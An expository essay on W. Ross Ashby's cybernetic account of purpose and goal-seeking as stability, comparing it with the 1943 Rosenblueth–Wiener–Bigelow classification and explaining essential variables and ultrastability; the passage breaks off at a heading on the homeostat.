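# W. Ross Ashby's account of purpose and goal-seeking as stability

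## Two proposals for explaining purpose without final causes

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He held that behaviour that looks goal-directed is the behaviour of a stable system made up of an organism and its environment. He developed this idea in a journal he kept from 1928 until his death, which runs to 7,189 pages according to ashby.info's *Journal of W. Ross Ashby*, the online archive of his papers.

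The puzzle behind this view is much older than cybernetics. Saying that a thirsty dog walks to its bowl in order to drink is a teleological explanation, which explains an action by the later result it serves. Taken literally, it puts the cause after the effect, since the dog drinks only after it has walked. Sometimes the bowl is empty and the dog never drinks, so the cause of its walk must be something already present when it got up.

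In Aristotelian philosophy, the end that an action serves is its "final cause", an idea modern science has had little use for. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the philosopher Richard Taylor's 1967 remark that physics had got rid of final causes, and adds that behaviourist psychologists, especially B. F. Skinner, then drove mind, meaning and even animal intelligence out of respectable science. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry instead located the cause in the agent's mind. His 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* holds that an action has a purpose when it occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. Since the expectation precedes the action, a later event does not have to cause an earlier one. But this leaves expectations themselves to be explained, and it is hard to see how a thermostat or an amoeba could have one. Ashby in 1940, and three researchers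 in the United States in 1943, tried to explain purpose without expectations.

### Ashby's argument of 1940

Ashby joined St Andrew's Mental Hospital in 1936 as its pathologist, bacteriologist and biochemist. By January 1938, according to ashby.info, the hospital's superintendent was reporting that Ashby had begun a study of "the theory of organization as applied to the nervous system". A one-line summary in his journal for May 1939 equates "Nirvanophilia", apparently his own word for a liking for rest, with stable equilibrium. His paper *Adaptiveness and Equilibrium* (1940) makes a similar connection between adaptive behaviour and stable equilibrium. Ashby observed that people recognise adaptive behaviour easily but have trouble defining it. He suggested that it might be the same thing as stable equilibrium, which physics had already defined.

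Ashby began with a cube, a sphere and a cone on a table, the cone balanced on its point. All three are in equilibrium because they stay where they are when left alone, but they respond differently to a push. The cube, tilted slightly, drops back onto its face, so its equilibrium is stable. The sphere rolls a little way and stays in its new place, so its equilibrium is neutral. The cone falls over, so its equilibrium is unstable. Stability therefore describes what a thing does after a disturbance, and cannot be seen by looking at the thing at rest. A swinging pendulum is also stable, so stability does not require stillness.

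Ashby then put the contrast in terms of variables, quantities that can change. A variable is in stable equilibrium if disturbing it sets up reactions that act back on it and oppose the disturbance. If the reactions reinforce the disturbance, the equilibrium is unstable. A reaction can act back on the variable that started it only if there is a circuit, and Ashby's example is a gas-heated incubator with a thermostat. If the air gets too warm, it swells a capsule, which narrows the gas supply, so the flame shrinks and the air cools. The circuit has turned a rise in temperature into a fall. This is negative feedback, a circuit of causes in which a deviation produces effects that reduce it. If the capsule were fitted the wrong way round, a warm incubator would get hotter still. In both versions, each part acts on the next in the present, and no future temperature acts as a cause.

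An animal that behaves adaptively affects its environment, and the environment affects the animal. The dog's lack of water makes it walk to the bowl, and the water in the bowl removes the lack. Animal and environment therefore form a circuit, like the parts of the incubator. Ashby held that a circuit implies an equilibrium, which must be either stable or unstable. Small disturbances constantly reach every physical object, and the first of them would send a system in unstable equilibrium further and further from that equilibrium until it destroyed itself. A living animal has survived a great many disturbances, so Ashby thought it certain that its equilibrium is stable.

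Ashby proposed, only as a working hypothesis, that adaptive behaviour *is* the behaviour of a system in stable equilibrium. He named four advantages: the concept of stable equilibrium is purely objective, avoids the metaphysical complications of "purpose", has a precise definition, and lends itself to quantitative study. The claim of objectivity seems fair, since anyone with a thermometer can check whether an incubator returns to its old temperature without attributing a purpose to it. The claim to avoid metaphysics depends entirely on whether the concept is objective. The claim of precision is more doubtful, because the definition by opposing reactions has a gap, which the American work later exposed. Ashby had yet to work out the mathematics; his journal summaries show him writing equations for his theory of the nervous system in March 1942.

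### Does whatever persists have to be stable?

The argument has a couple of gaps. One is that a circuit does not have to contain an equilibrium. Suppose two quantities *x* and *y* drive each other, with *x* growing at the rate 1 + *y*² and *y* at the rate 1 + *x*². Each affects the other, so the circuit is complete, but both rates are always at least 1, so the pair has no equilibrium. Ashby could answer that nothing living works like that. That is probably true, but then the equilibrium comes from facts about living things and not from the circuit.

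Ashby's own three solids reveal a problem with inferring that something is stable because it persists. The sphere persists through any number of small pushes, but its equilibrium is neutral. The cone loses its upright position when pushed, but it still exists as a cone, lying stably on its side. Inferring stability from persistence therefore requires specifying which variables must persist and within what limits. For an animal, the obvious candidates are quantities such as blood glucose, which Ashby later called essential variables. The length of observation also matters. A slow drift can outlast the observer, so a year of persistence shows only that a system can withstand the disturbances it met that year.

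With those additions the inference is sound, but its conclusion nearly restates its premise. From the fact that a system has stayed within stated limits, under certain disturbances and for a certain time, we conclude that it stays within those limits under such disturbances over such a time. This does not explain how the animal came to be that way.

Ashby revised his account along these lines in his journal. In the spring of 1942, in *Volume 05 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1941), he wrote that equilibrium means not moving out of a given region, a definition that no longer mentions opposing reactions. That autumn he decided that equilibrium belongs to a path, the succession of states a system goes through, and he called one common special type "normal" equilibrium. He then defined adapted behaviour as the behaviour of any system around a point of normal equilibrium. He indexed the page "Adaptation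 is equilibrium", keeping his 1940 hypothesis despite the revisions.

Other entries are harder to reconcile with it. In August 1941 Ashby noted that brain activity will sometimes lead an animal "with great ingenuity, to its death", and that survival is a by-product of what brains do. If so, a brain can work normally while its animal fails to survive. In February 1943, according to the summaries on ashby.info, he separated the adapted state from the process of finding it, and a few months later he concluded that non-adaptation is the normal condition and that adaptation needs some special reason. The 1940 paper gives no such reason. Ashby's answer was a mechanism of trial and error, and in 1947 he built a four-unit machine called the homeostat to demonstrate it, as Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

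### The classification of 1943

The American proposal grew out of work on anti-aircraft gunnery. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and the engineer Julian Bigelow had spent part of the war on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between the present state of affairs and another state. Wiener and Bigelow developed this idea in a short philosophical paper with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who was then at Harvard.

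Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object from outside, by its input (events that change it) and its output (changes it makes in its surroundings), and leave its internal structure aside. Behaviour, for them, is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That takes in nearly everything, so they cut it down by successive divisions:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown object does not, and neither does a soaring bird.
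- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour involves *feedback* if signals from the goal modify the movement while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for that.
- Feedback behaviour is *predictive* if the object heads for where its goal is going to be. A cat runs towards the mouse's future position, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

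Rosenblueth and colleagues divided prediction into orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Using a bow or a sling requires a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that part of the gap between human beings and other mammals lies in the order of prediction they can manage.

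"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its designer's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also be fired at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because its goal is part of how it works.

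The distinction between the clock and the torpedo depends on a definition of purpose that uses the loose phrase "may be interpreted", and Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because of voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink but does not choose each muscle contraction, which follows automatically. They said the purpose of such an act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. That may be true of people, but it does not help distinguish torpedoes from clocks, because torpedoes do not make decisions.

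The proposal therefore depends mainly on feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but a few lines later they described purposeful behaviour without it. These statements are consistent only if the snake's strike counts as involving feedback because signals from the frog reached the snake before it moved. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by its own error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state interpreted as its purpose.

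### Corrections that overshoot

Their best example is of goal-seeking that fails. A machine steers by light towards a moving lamp. When the lamp shifts, the machine turns to follow and swings too far. The light now reaches it more strongly from the other side, so it turns back harder and overshoots by more. The swings grow and the machine misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance of movement at rest. But when asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the patient swings the hand more and more widely as the glass comes near, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

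Ashby's 1940 definition is wrong for this patient. It counts a variable as stable if disturbing it sets up opposing reactions. Every movement of the patient's hand opposes the error that provoked it, so the hand is in stable equilibrium by this definition, even though the patient spills water all over the floor.

The rule leaves out the size and timing of corrections, which also determine whether the error dies away. Suppose each correction subtracts *k* times the current error *e*, so that the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. Any positive *k* opposes the error. With *k* = 0.5, the errors run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and die away. With *k* = 2, they alternate between 1 and −1 forever. With *k* = 2.5, they run 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and keep growing. Delay can also make errors grow, because a correction that arrives half a swing late pushes in the direction the error is already going. Rosenblueth and colleagues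 said that badly damped feedback turns positive at some frequencies.

The case is consistent with Ashby's larger idea. The patient's hand is plainly unstable if we judge it as he judged the cube and the cone, by what happens after the push. Only his description of stability in terms of opposing reactions fails, and he had written a better one in his journal, about staying within a region, some months before the American paper appeared in January 1943.

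### Where the proposals differ

Both proposals do away with causes that lie in the future. Ashby traces a circuit and finds only present causes in it, while Rosenblueth and colleagues mostly avoid discussing causality. They say teleology was discredited because people defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and scientists rejected purpose along with that cause. Purpose as they define it is independent of causality, "initial or final", and they advise anyone who studies it to leave causality alone. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a later account of feedback control, credits them with explaining purpose by present causes that act in a circle. This describes the torpedo well, but as an explanation it is closer to Ashby's incubator than to anything Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote.

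Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to make the word "teleology" usable again by giving it a narrow meaning, while Ashby wanted to stop using "purpose" and talk about stability instead.

The two proposals also treat particular cases differently. Ashby's definition does not distinguish the cube on the table from an adapted animal, since both are stable, whereas the 1943 scheme excludes the cube at the first division because it supplies no energy. The 1943 scheme counts the snake's strike as purposeful even though no signal from the frog corrects it. Ashby would have to look for his circuit over a longer period, in which the snake gets hungry, strikes, eats and stops being hungry. The 1943 scheme also has a separate class for predictive behavior, such as the cat running to where the mouse will be, while Ashby's paper has no separate account of prediction.

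The two papers appear to be independent. The American paper has no references. None of the summaries Ashby wrote for his journal entries from July 1941 to the start of August 1943 mentions it, though this is weak evidence because a summary leaves out most of an entry. The earliest of his works listed as citing it in Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* is his 1949 review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which is also listed as citing his own 1940 paper. He cited both papers again in his 1952 review of G. Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology*. Asaro says that historians often date the birth of cybernetics to 1943, which is three years after Ashby's paper.

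### Taylor's objection

The philosophical reply came in October 1950, when one issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed an attack by Richard Taylor of Brown University, an answer by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) went through the 1943 definitions one at a time. It objected that if behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object behaves whenever the things around it move. The objection is correct but does little damage to the definitions, because the next division excludes static objects, which put out no energy.

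Taylor's more serious objection was to the word "correlation," which the definition of a goal depends on but which Rosenblueth and colleagues used once and never defined. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some relation to each other. Everything stands in some spatial relation to everything else at every moment, so the only restriction left is that the condition be *final*, and many processes reach a final condition. A clock that nobody winds stops at a definite time with its hands at a definite angle, and the definition gives no reason to deny that this is its goal. Taylor argued that nobody can pick out the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

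In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) listed what Richard Taylor had attacked: their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their view of the vague as opposed to the general, their use of "correlation", and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They remarked that he seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. In reply, they described a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being drives the car or suitable sense organs and controls guide it.

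This is an effective argument that the same analysis can cover people and machines, but it does not resolve the difficulty about goals, because the example states the car's purpose before the analysis starts. If a car stays ten metres behind a man, an observer who sees only its movements on that stretch of road cannot tell whether it is failing to catch him or succeeding in tailing him. Feedback also has trouble explaining the pursuit of something that is not there. A man who searches a drawer for a key that is in his coat has a purpose, but he receives no signals from the key.

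Taylor conceded in his rejoinder that he had offered no account of purpose himself, and he tried to give one in terms of belief and desire. He also noted that Perry had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

Taylor was not criticizing Ashby, whose account handles the stopped clock better. If someone moves the hands forward an hour, they stay there instead of returning to where they stopped. The stopped position is therefore not a stable equilibrium, and an observer can establish this by experiment without considering anyone's wishes. But the cube passes the same test, because it returns to its position whenever someone tilts it, and hardly anyone would say that a cube has a purpose.

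## How goal-seeking follows from the stability of animal and environment together

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gave a way to find which of an animal's variables have to stay within limits and what those limits are, neither of which he had specified in his 1940 argument. The book is about learning. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk almost into it, but a grown cat sits where the warmth is comfortable. Ashby asked what kind of mechanism could change like this, and why the change is usually for the better.

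### Ruling out later advantage as a cause

Ashby began by assuming that an animal did what it did because "its physical and chemical nature at that moment allowed it no other action", and never because the action would be useful later. He said that explaining an action by its later usefulness would be circular, since he was trying to explain why animals do what is good for them.

The rule excludes future advantages as causes, but it allows advantages that earlier animals had. Ashby explained coughing by natural selection. An animal that is bad at clearing its windpipe is less likely to survive, so the animals alive today have inherited a mechanism for doing it. He still used words like "end" and "means", and called the brain "a specialised means to survival". Such wording is harmless as long as any particular cough is explained only by the irritated windpipe, the nerves and the muscles.

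### Systems, states and fields

Ashby wanted terms that would apply equally to animals and machines, and that referred only to things an experimenter could measure. He defines a variable as any quantity that a pointer on a dial could show. A real pendulum has infinitely many variables, including the chemical composition of the bob and its degree of bacterial contamination, so the experimenter has to choose some of them. Ashby uses *system* to mean this list of chosen variables, not the physical object.

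The *state* of a system is the set of values its variables have at one moment. If the experimenter releases the system from some state, it passes through a succession of states, which Ashby called a *line of behaviour*. The *field* is all the lines of behaviour from every starting state. In one experiment he cited, researchers bled dogs severely, put them on a standard diet, and recorded their weight and blood haemoglobin every week. Plotting weight against haemoglobin gives one line for each starting state. The researchers tried four starting states, so the graph's four lines are a rough sketch of the field.

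Some lists of variables are useless because the same state can lead to different behaviour. If the list for a pendulum contains only its angle, the state is the same whether the bob is passing through the vertical to the left or to the right. Adding the bob's velocity removes the ambiguity. Ashby called a system "absolute" if each state is always followed by the same line of behaviour, no matter how the system got there. He later preferred the clearer term "state-determined", and the appendix chapter "The Absolute System" became *The State-determined System* (1960) in the second edition.

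An observer can choose any list of variables, but whether that list is state-determined depends on the system. Ashby imagined someone who observes two independently swinging pendulums only through dials, which show the angle and momentum of each pendulum, the brightness of the lighting, and the time. By trial alone, this person would discover that exactly three lists are state-determined: the two variables of one pendulum, the two variables of the other, and all four together.

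Ashby treated a free-living animal and its environment as a single state-determined system. He defined the environment as the variables that affect the animal plus those the animal affects. The boundary between animal and environment is partly a matter of convenience, since a mechanic's artificial arm can count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery the mechanic is struggling with.

The circuit between animal and environment is sometimes hard to see. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave some ducklings a tin of water every morning, and on the sixth morning he gave them the tin empty. They went through the motions of drinking and washing for about ten minutes. The next day they gave up sooner, and the day after that they waddled up to the dry tin and left. The tin had acted back on them over several days. This account improves on the 1943 paper's "signals from the goal", because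 absent water can't send signals, but an empty tin can still affect a duckling. It doesn't settle what the ducklings were trying to reach on the first dry morning.

### Stability as staying within a region

Stability is defined relative to a chosen region of the field. A line of behaviour that starts in the region is stable if it never leaves, and a system is stable in that region if all its lines there are stable. In Ashby's example, if a thermostat set to 37°C is warmed to 40°C, one can predict that its temperature will then stay between, say, 36°C and 40°C. If the thermostat was assembled with a part reversed, one can't predict any limits without new facts, such as the melting point of its solder.

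Stability is therefore a property of the chosen variables, not of an object. A square card balanced on one edge is unstable if someone pushes it at right angles to the edge but, at least in theory, stable if someone tilts it along the edge.

### The pendulum, the thermostat and the searchlight

When someone displaces a stable system from its equilibrium and lets go, it moves back, and its movement varies with the displacement. Ashby used a pendulum to counter the view, sometimes held, that this matching of movement to displacement is intelligent and peculiar to living things. A pendulum displaced to either side develops a force in the opposite direction, so the force always points towards the centre. A mediaeval scientist, he wrote, would have said "the pendulum seeks the centre". Ashby accepted this description and concluded that one may describe the behaviour of a stable system as goal-seeking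 without metaphysical implications.

A single lifeless example is enough to refute the claim that matched reactions require intelligence. It shows that stable systems can be described as seeking goals, but not that everything that seeks a goal does so by being stable.

A system can also be stable by Ashby's definition without returning to where it was before a disturbance. If friction is high enough to stop the sphere on the table at once, it stays wherever someone puts it. No line of behaviour leaves a region marked out on the table, so the system is stable, yet the sphere never goes back. The appendix to *Design for a Brain* supplies the missing condition by defining "normal" stability, in which all the lines stay in the region and also meet at one point. This idea seems to descend from the "normal" equilibrium in Ashby's 1942 journal. Goal-seeking follows from normal stability, not from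 stability alone. Even normal stability is slightly too strict for many real thermostats, which settle into a small oscillation around the set temperature. Ashby said he had little interest in what happens at the exact centre.

His next two examples have movable goals. When someone changes the thermostat setting on a water bath, the bath's temperature follows. A radar-guided searchlight detects pulses reflected from an aircraft and turns to reduce the angle between its beam and the source of the reflections, so when the aircraft swerves, the searchlight follows. Ashby called both machines "error-controlled" because the difference between their present state and the equilibrium partly controls what they do. He added an automatic anti-aircraft gun that receives reflections from both the target and the gun's own bursting shells, and uses each miss to improve the next shot. He held that nobody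 could tell it from a gun with a human crew by its behaviour.

Having a movable goal does not sharply distinguish these machines from the pendulum, since moving the pendulum's pivot a metre to the left also moves the bob's resting point a metre to the left. A bigger difference is the source of energy. A pendulum swings with the energy of the push, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class it as passive and exclude it before considering purpose. The thermostat burns gas and the searchlight uses electricity, so both are active.

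Ashby knew about this difference. At the start of the same chapter, he noted that the cube, the sphere and the cone each contain a fixed quantity of energy, and said that he would consider systems with an abundant supply. The pendulum, like the cube, has a fixed quantity. But his definition of stability does not mention energy, so it does not exclude the pendulum. A supply of energy matters because it lets a system keep working against a disturbance that does not stop. A thermostat in a cold room keeps the heater burning extra gas for as long as the cold lasts, while a pendulum in a steady wind only hangs at an angle.

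Ashby thought that stability could also explain persistence. The psychologist William McDougall had contrasted a billiard ball, which goes wherever a push sends it, with a guinea pig on a lawn. The guinea pig runs back to its hole, turns back whenever someone pushes it away, and tries to get around obstacles. Ashby replied that McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example of stability. A line of behaviour can reach the equilibrium indirectly. If the parts of a machine block the direct route, one variable may move away from its final value, stay there while another variable changes, and then return. An observer who thought the machine was alive might credit it with foresight.

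This explains detours around obstacles that are already there, because they help determine the shape of the field, but it doesn't explain how the guinea pig copes with a new obstacle. Putting a box in its path gives the system a different field, which may not be stable even though the old one was. For example, a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is stable, but a small wall can stop it before it gets there.

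### Which variables have to stay within limits

For an animal, the region that matters is the one in which it stays alive. An animal's matter and energy remain after it dies, so Ashby needed another way to distinguish a live animal from a dead one. He used what he called the essential variables, which are closely related to survival and so closely linked with one another that a marked change in any of them sooner or later produces marked changes in the rest. If a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing soon stops, its temperature falls to that of the room, and the bacteria in its tissues multiply. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him.

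Ashby also gave a test for finding the essential variables without knowing any physiology. The experimenter starts members of a species from many different states and observes what follows. A variable is essential if a large change in it leads to deviations that grow until the animal has turned into something very different. After a large change in other variables, the deviations are temporary. Ashby admitted that the test ranks the variables by importance only approximately, but said that his argument does not depend on the exact order.

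The words "very different" are a bigger problem than the approximate order. A certain hormonal change turns a caterpillar into a pupa, which is very different from a caterpillar but is not dead. Someone applying the test would still have to know which changes count as death.

Ashby then defined a form of behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. He illustrated this with blood glucose. If the concentration falls below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues starve of energy, and if it rises above about 0.18 per cent, other undesirable effects occur. At about 0.07 per cent, before the tissues starve, adrenaline prompts the liver to release glucose from its reserves, and the animal also gets hungry and eats. If the concentration rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver, muscles and skin remove glucose from the blood. Above 0.18 per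 cent, the kidneys excrete it. Keeping this one variable steady takes a lot of activity in other variables.

In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) asked in what sense a variable is essential if it can leave its limits without causing death. The limits could be set well inside the lethal ones, as Ashby's figures for glucose seem to be. But Ashby defined survival as keeping every essential variable within its limits. By that definition, the many people with diabetes who live for decades with blood glucose often above 0.18 per cent have not survived. If the limits are instead the lethal ones, crossing them can no longer serve as a warning. Ashby's theory therefore needs one set of limits that marks danger and another that marks death.

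The same definition covers learned behaviour. The kitten's behaviour lets it get burnt or stay cold, so it is not adapted. The experienced cat moves away when the fire burns fiercely and closer when it burns low, so its skin temperature stays within limits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Adaptation* contains an extract from the 1960 edition with the same definition and almost the same wording about the cat, so Ashby kept this view when he revised the book.

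Ashby extended the definition to civilised human life. A house keeps the air at an even temperature and the skin dry, and its chimneys keep smoke out of the rooms. A car spares its passengers' feet and muscles, its springs reduce the stress of jolts, and its brakes prevent the much larger stress of a collision. The house example is convincing, but the car example depends on comparing a driver with someone who walks the same distance, or with someone in a car without brakes. A person who stayed at home would avoid sore feet and the risk of a collision, so the essential variables do not explain why anyone makes the trip. Ashby himself asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted, and answered only that he was dealing primarily with simpler creatures.

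### The cat by the fire

After specifying a region, Ashby restated his 1940 hypothesis as the claim that adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system, whose region of stability is the one in which all the essential variables are within their limits. The system includes both the animal and its environment, so the stability belongs to the two together. Ashby pointed out that to make a gas thermostat stable, a designer has to know the direction of six effects, such as whether warmth makes the capsule expand and which way the capsule moves the lever. Knowing only five of them is not enough to tell whether the thermostat will be stable.

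Ashby gave no equations for the cat, but a simple pair shows the same thing. Let *x* be how much warmer the cat's skin is than the comfortable temperature, and let *y* be how far the cat has moved towards the fire from its comfortable spot. Suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 2*y*

d*y*/d*t* = −*x*

In the first equation, the −*x* means that overheated skin loses its excess heat, and the 2*y* means that being closer to the fire warms the skin. The second equation describes how the cat backs away when it is too hot and approaches when it is too cold.

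Two numbers determine whether such a pair is stable. For d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *by* and d*y*/d*t* = *cx* + *dy*, the trace is *a* + *d* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The pair returns to equilibrium from every starting state if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the trace is −1 and the determinant is (−1)(0) − (2)(−1) = 2, so the pair is stable. A cat that starts too hot backs away a little too far, gets slightly cold, and comes forward again. Each full swing is about 9 per cent as large as the one before.

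Reversing the cat's response, so that it approaches when it is too hot, gives d*y*/d*t* = +*x* and changes the determinant to −2. If the cat starts at its comfortable spot with *x* = 1, the excess first falls to about 0.8 as the skin cools, then grows to about 49 by *t* = 5, although a real cat would be badly burnt long before then.

The same cat can form a stable pair with a different environment, so this need not be a defect in the cat. Suppose we put it in a hot room with a block of ice in place of the fire, so that moving closer cools it: d*x*/d*t* = −*x* − 2*y*. The trace is −1, as it is in all four possible cases, and the determinant is 2 again, so the pair is stable.

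| Cat's response to being too hot | Effect of moving closer | Determinant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs away | Warms the skin | 2 | Returns to comfort |
| Approaches | Warms the skin | −2 | Runs away |
| Backs away | Cools the skin | −2 | Runs away |
| Approaches | Cools the skin | 2 | Returns to comfort |

The determinant here is the product of the two effects around the circuit, with its sign changed. Reversing one effect changes the sign of the product, and reversing both changes it back. So a response is correct only in combination with a particular environment.

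Real environments are sometimes reversed. A compound microscope, for example, reverses the image, so a student who sees the object too far to the right has to push the slide further right to centre it. This is the opposite of the response that was correct for everything the student had handled before. Ashby noted that students are clumsy at first but adjust within days.

The strength of an effect can matter as much as its direction. In one of Ashby's examples, *x* on its own grows at the rate *x*, while *y* changes at the rate −2*x* − 3*y*. If *y* affects *x* with strength 2, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x* + 2*y*, the determinant is 1 and the pair is stable. If the strength is 1, the determinant is −1 and the pair is unstable. Ashby also gave a system of three variables in which each variable is stable when the other two are fixed, and each pair is stable when the third is fixed. All three together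 are unstable, so testing every pair would not reveal the instability.

### Systems that never settle

By 1960 Ashby was making a much more general claim, stated in the summary of the second edition: all isolated state-determined systems "go towards states of equilibrium", whatever state they start in. His reasoning, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, is that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that goes to equilibrium passes from a large number of possible states to a small number. In this sense it selects some states and rejects the rest.

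Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, objected that this is an overstatement. The counterexample is a chaotic Hamiltonian system, roughly a frictionless mechanical system whose motion is very sensitive to where it starts. Such a system can wander over essentially all the states open to it and never settle. It also does not select states, because a set of starting states that fills a certain volume always fills the same volume as the system moves, so it can never shrink to a few states.

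The cat that approaches when it is too hot is a simpler counterexample. Its equations are state-determined and have an equilibrium at *x* = 0, *y* = 0, but almost every line of behaviour moves away from it and never returns. Ashby could reply that a real runaway ends when something breaks, and that what is left settles down. That is often true, but it happens because of the materials, not because the system is state-determined.

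Shalizi proposed replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor". An attractor is a set of states that lines of behaviour approach from nearby and then do not leave. An equilibrium can be an attractor with one state. The small oscillation of a thermostat is an attractor with many states, and on a chaotic attractor the system never repeats itself but stays within bounds. With this change, much of Ashby's argument about selection survives. If a system loses energy to friction and its variables stay within bounds, a batch of starting states typically shrinks towards an attractor. Animals lose energy all the time and replace it by eating, so they are plausibly systems of this kind.

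Ashby's definition of adaptation does not need to change, because it requires only that the essential variables stay within limits, and a beating heart can do that without ever being at rest. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had already described survival in this way, without requiring an equilibrium. A mouse is sure to survive an event if the event takes every state in which the mouse is alive to a state in which it is still alive.

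When a system has a stable equilibrium, an observer can name that state as its goal, such as the centre or 37°C. A system on a chaotic attractor doesn't settle into a single state, so the observer can say only that it stays within a certain region.

Attractors are also not necessarily good for the animal. A dead cat cools to the temperature of the room, and if someone warms it, it cools again. This equilibrium is stable but well outside the physiological limits. Even if every animal were certain to settle into some attractor, Ashby would still have to explain why living animals so often settle into one that keeps them alive.

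## How a machine finds stable behaviour by trial, and what sets its goal

Ashby proposed that an animal in trouble keeps changing its behaviour until the trouble ends. The zoologist H. S. Jennings had watched something like this in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains over a *Stentor*, it fed as usual at first. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the current of water that carries food to its mouth, contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Ashby thought Jennings had grasped the main point, that aimless changes can lead to adaptation if something rejects the bad ones and keeps the good ones. (*Stentor* usually goes through its reactions in the same order, so it isn't the best example of aimless change.) But Jennings gave no physical reason for this selection.

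### Step-functions and critical states

Ashby's explanation depends on a kind of variable he called a step-function, which stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new value. For example, the electrical resistance of a fuse stays low until the current melts the wire, then becomes very high. A critical state is one at which a step-function jumps, such as the current that blows the fuse or the length at which a piece of elastic snaps. Hardly any real variable changes instantaneously, but Ashby counted a variable as a step-function if its jumps are fast compared with the other changes under study.

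Suppose that a system has some ordinary variables, which Ashby called main variables, and some step-functions that affect how the main variables act on one another. While the step-functions stay constant, the main variables have one field. When a step-function jumps, they get another, just as reversing one sign in the equations for the cat by the fire gave the cat a different field. This produces a search:

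1. The main variables follow the line of behaviour that their present field gives them.
2. If that line reaches a critical state, a step-function jumps.
3. The main variables now have a new field, and they follow a new line from wherever they had got to.
4. The search stops when the line they are on never reaches a critical state, because nothing then makes a step-function jump.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable if it has so many step-functions that in practice it won't run out of new fields. No part of the system has to compare fields or recognise a good one, because a bad field drives the variables to a critical state, which causes the field to be replaced, and this repeats until a good field occurs.

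The search can also reject a field that contains a stable equilibrium. In one of Ashby's examples, with two main variables, the third field had such an equilibrium, but the variables happened to be at a point where the line of behaviour led further out. The system therefore rejected that field and stopped at the fourth.

Ashby used step-functions to settle an old dispute about whether a machine can be fully determinate and still change spontaneously. An observer who records every variable, including the step-functions, finds a single permanent field, while one who records only the main variables sees the system switch from one regular way of behaving to another for no visible reason.

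Avoiding critical states is a weaker condition than stability. A field can meet this condition even if it has unstable lines that the system never happened to follow, or a resting point right next to a critical state. Ashby answered that small random disturbances sooner or later push the variables of such a system into a critical state, and the field is lost. The fields that survive these disturbances tend to be ones whose lines all lead to a point well inside the region. This fills a gap in the argument about goal-seeking, which needs lines that meet at one point, not just stay within bounds.

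### Why the critical states must come before the lethal ones

An animal's critical states have to lie between the normal values of its essential variables and the values that kill it. If they lay beyond the lethal limits, the animal would die before it tried anything new. If they lay too close to normal, everyday fluctuations would keep destroying behaviour that worked. The critical states can therefore mark where danger begins. Ashby's definition of survival did not distinguish these limits from the ones at which the animal dies.

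Ashby gave examples of what happens without such a warning. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they swallow a tasteless poison as if it were food. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who had never been able to feel pain. At the age of one she did not complain about a fractured and dislocated arm, and several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

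A warning is also useless if it comes at the same moment as the harm. Ashby pointed out that traps and stalking cats both work this way, since the cat gives its prey no sign of danger until the last moment. An ultrastable system has no defence against either, and Ashby counted this in the theory's favour because animals often have none.

### The homeostat

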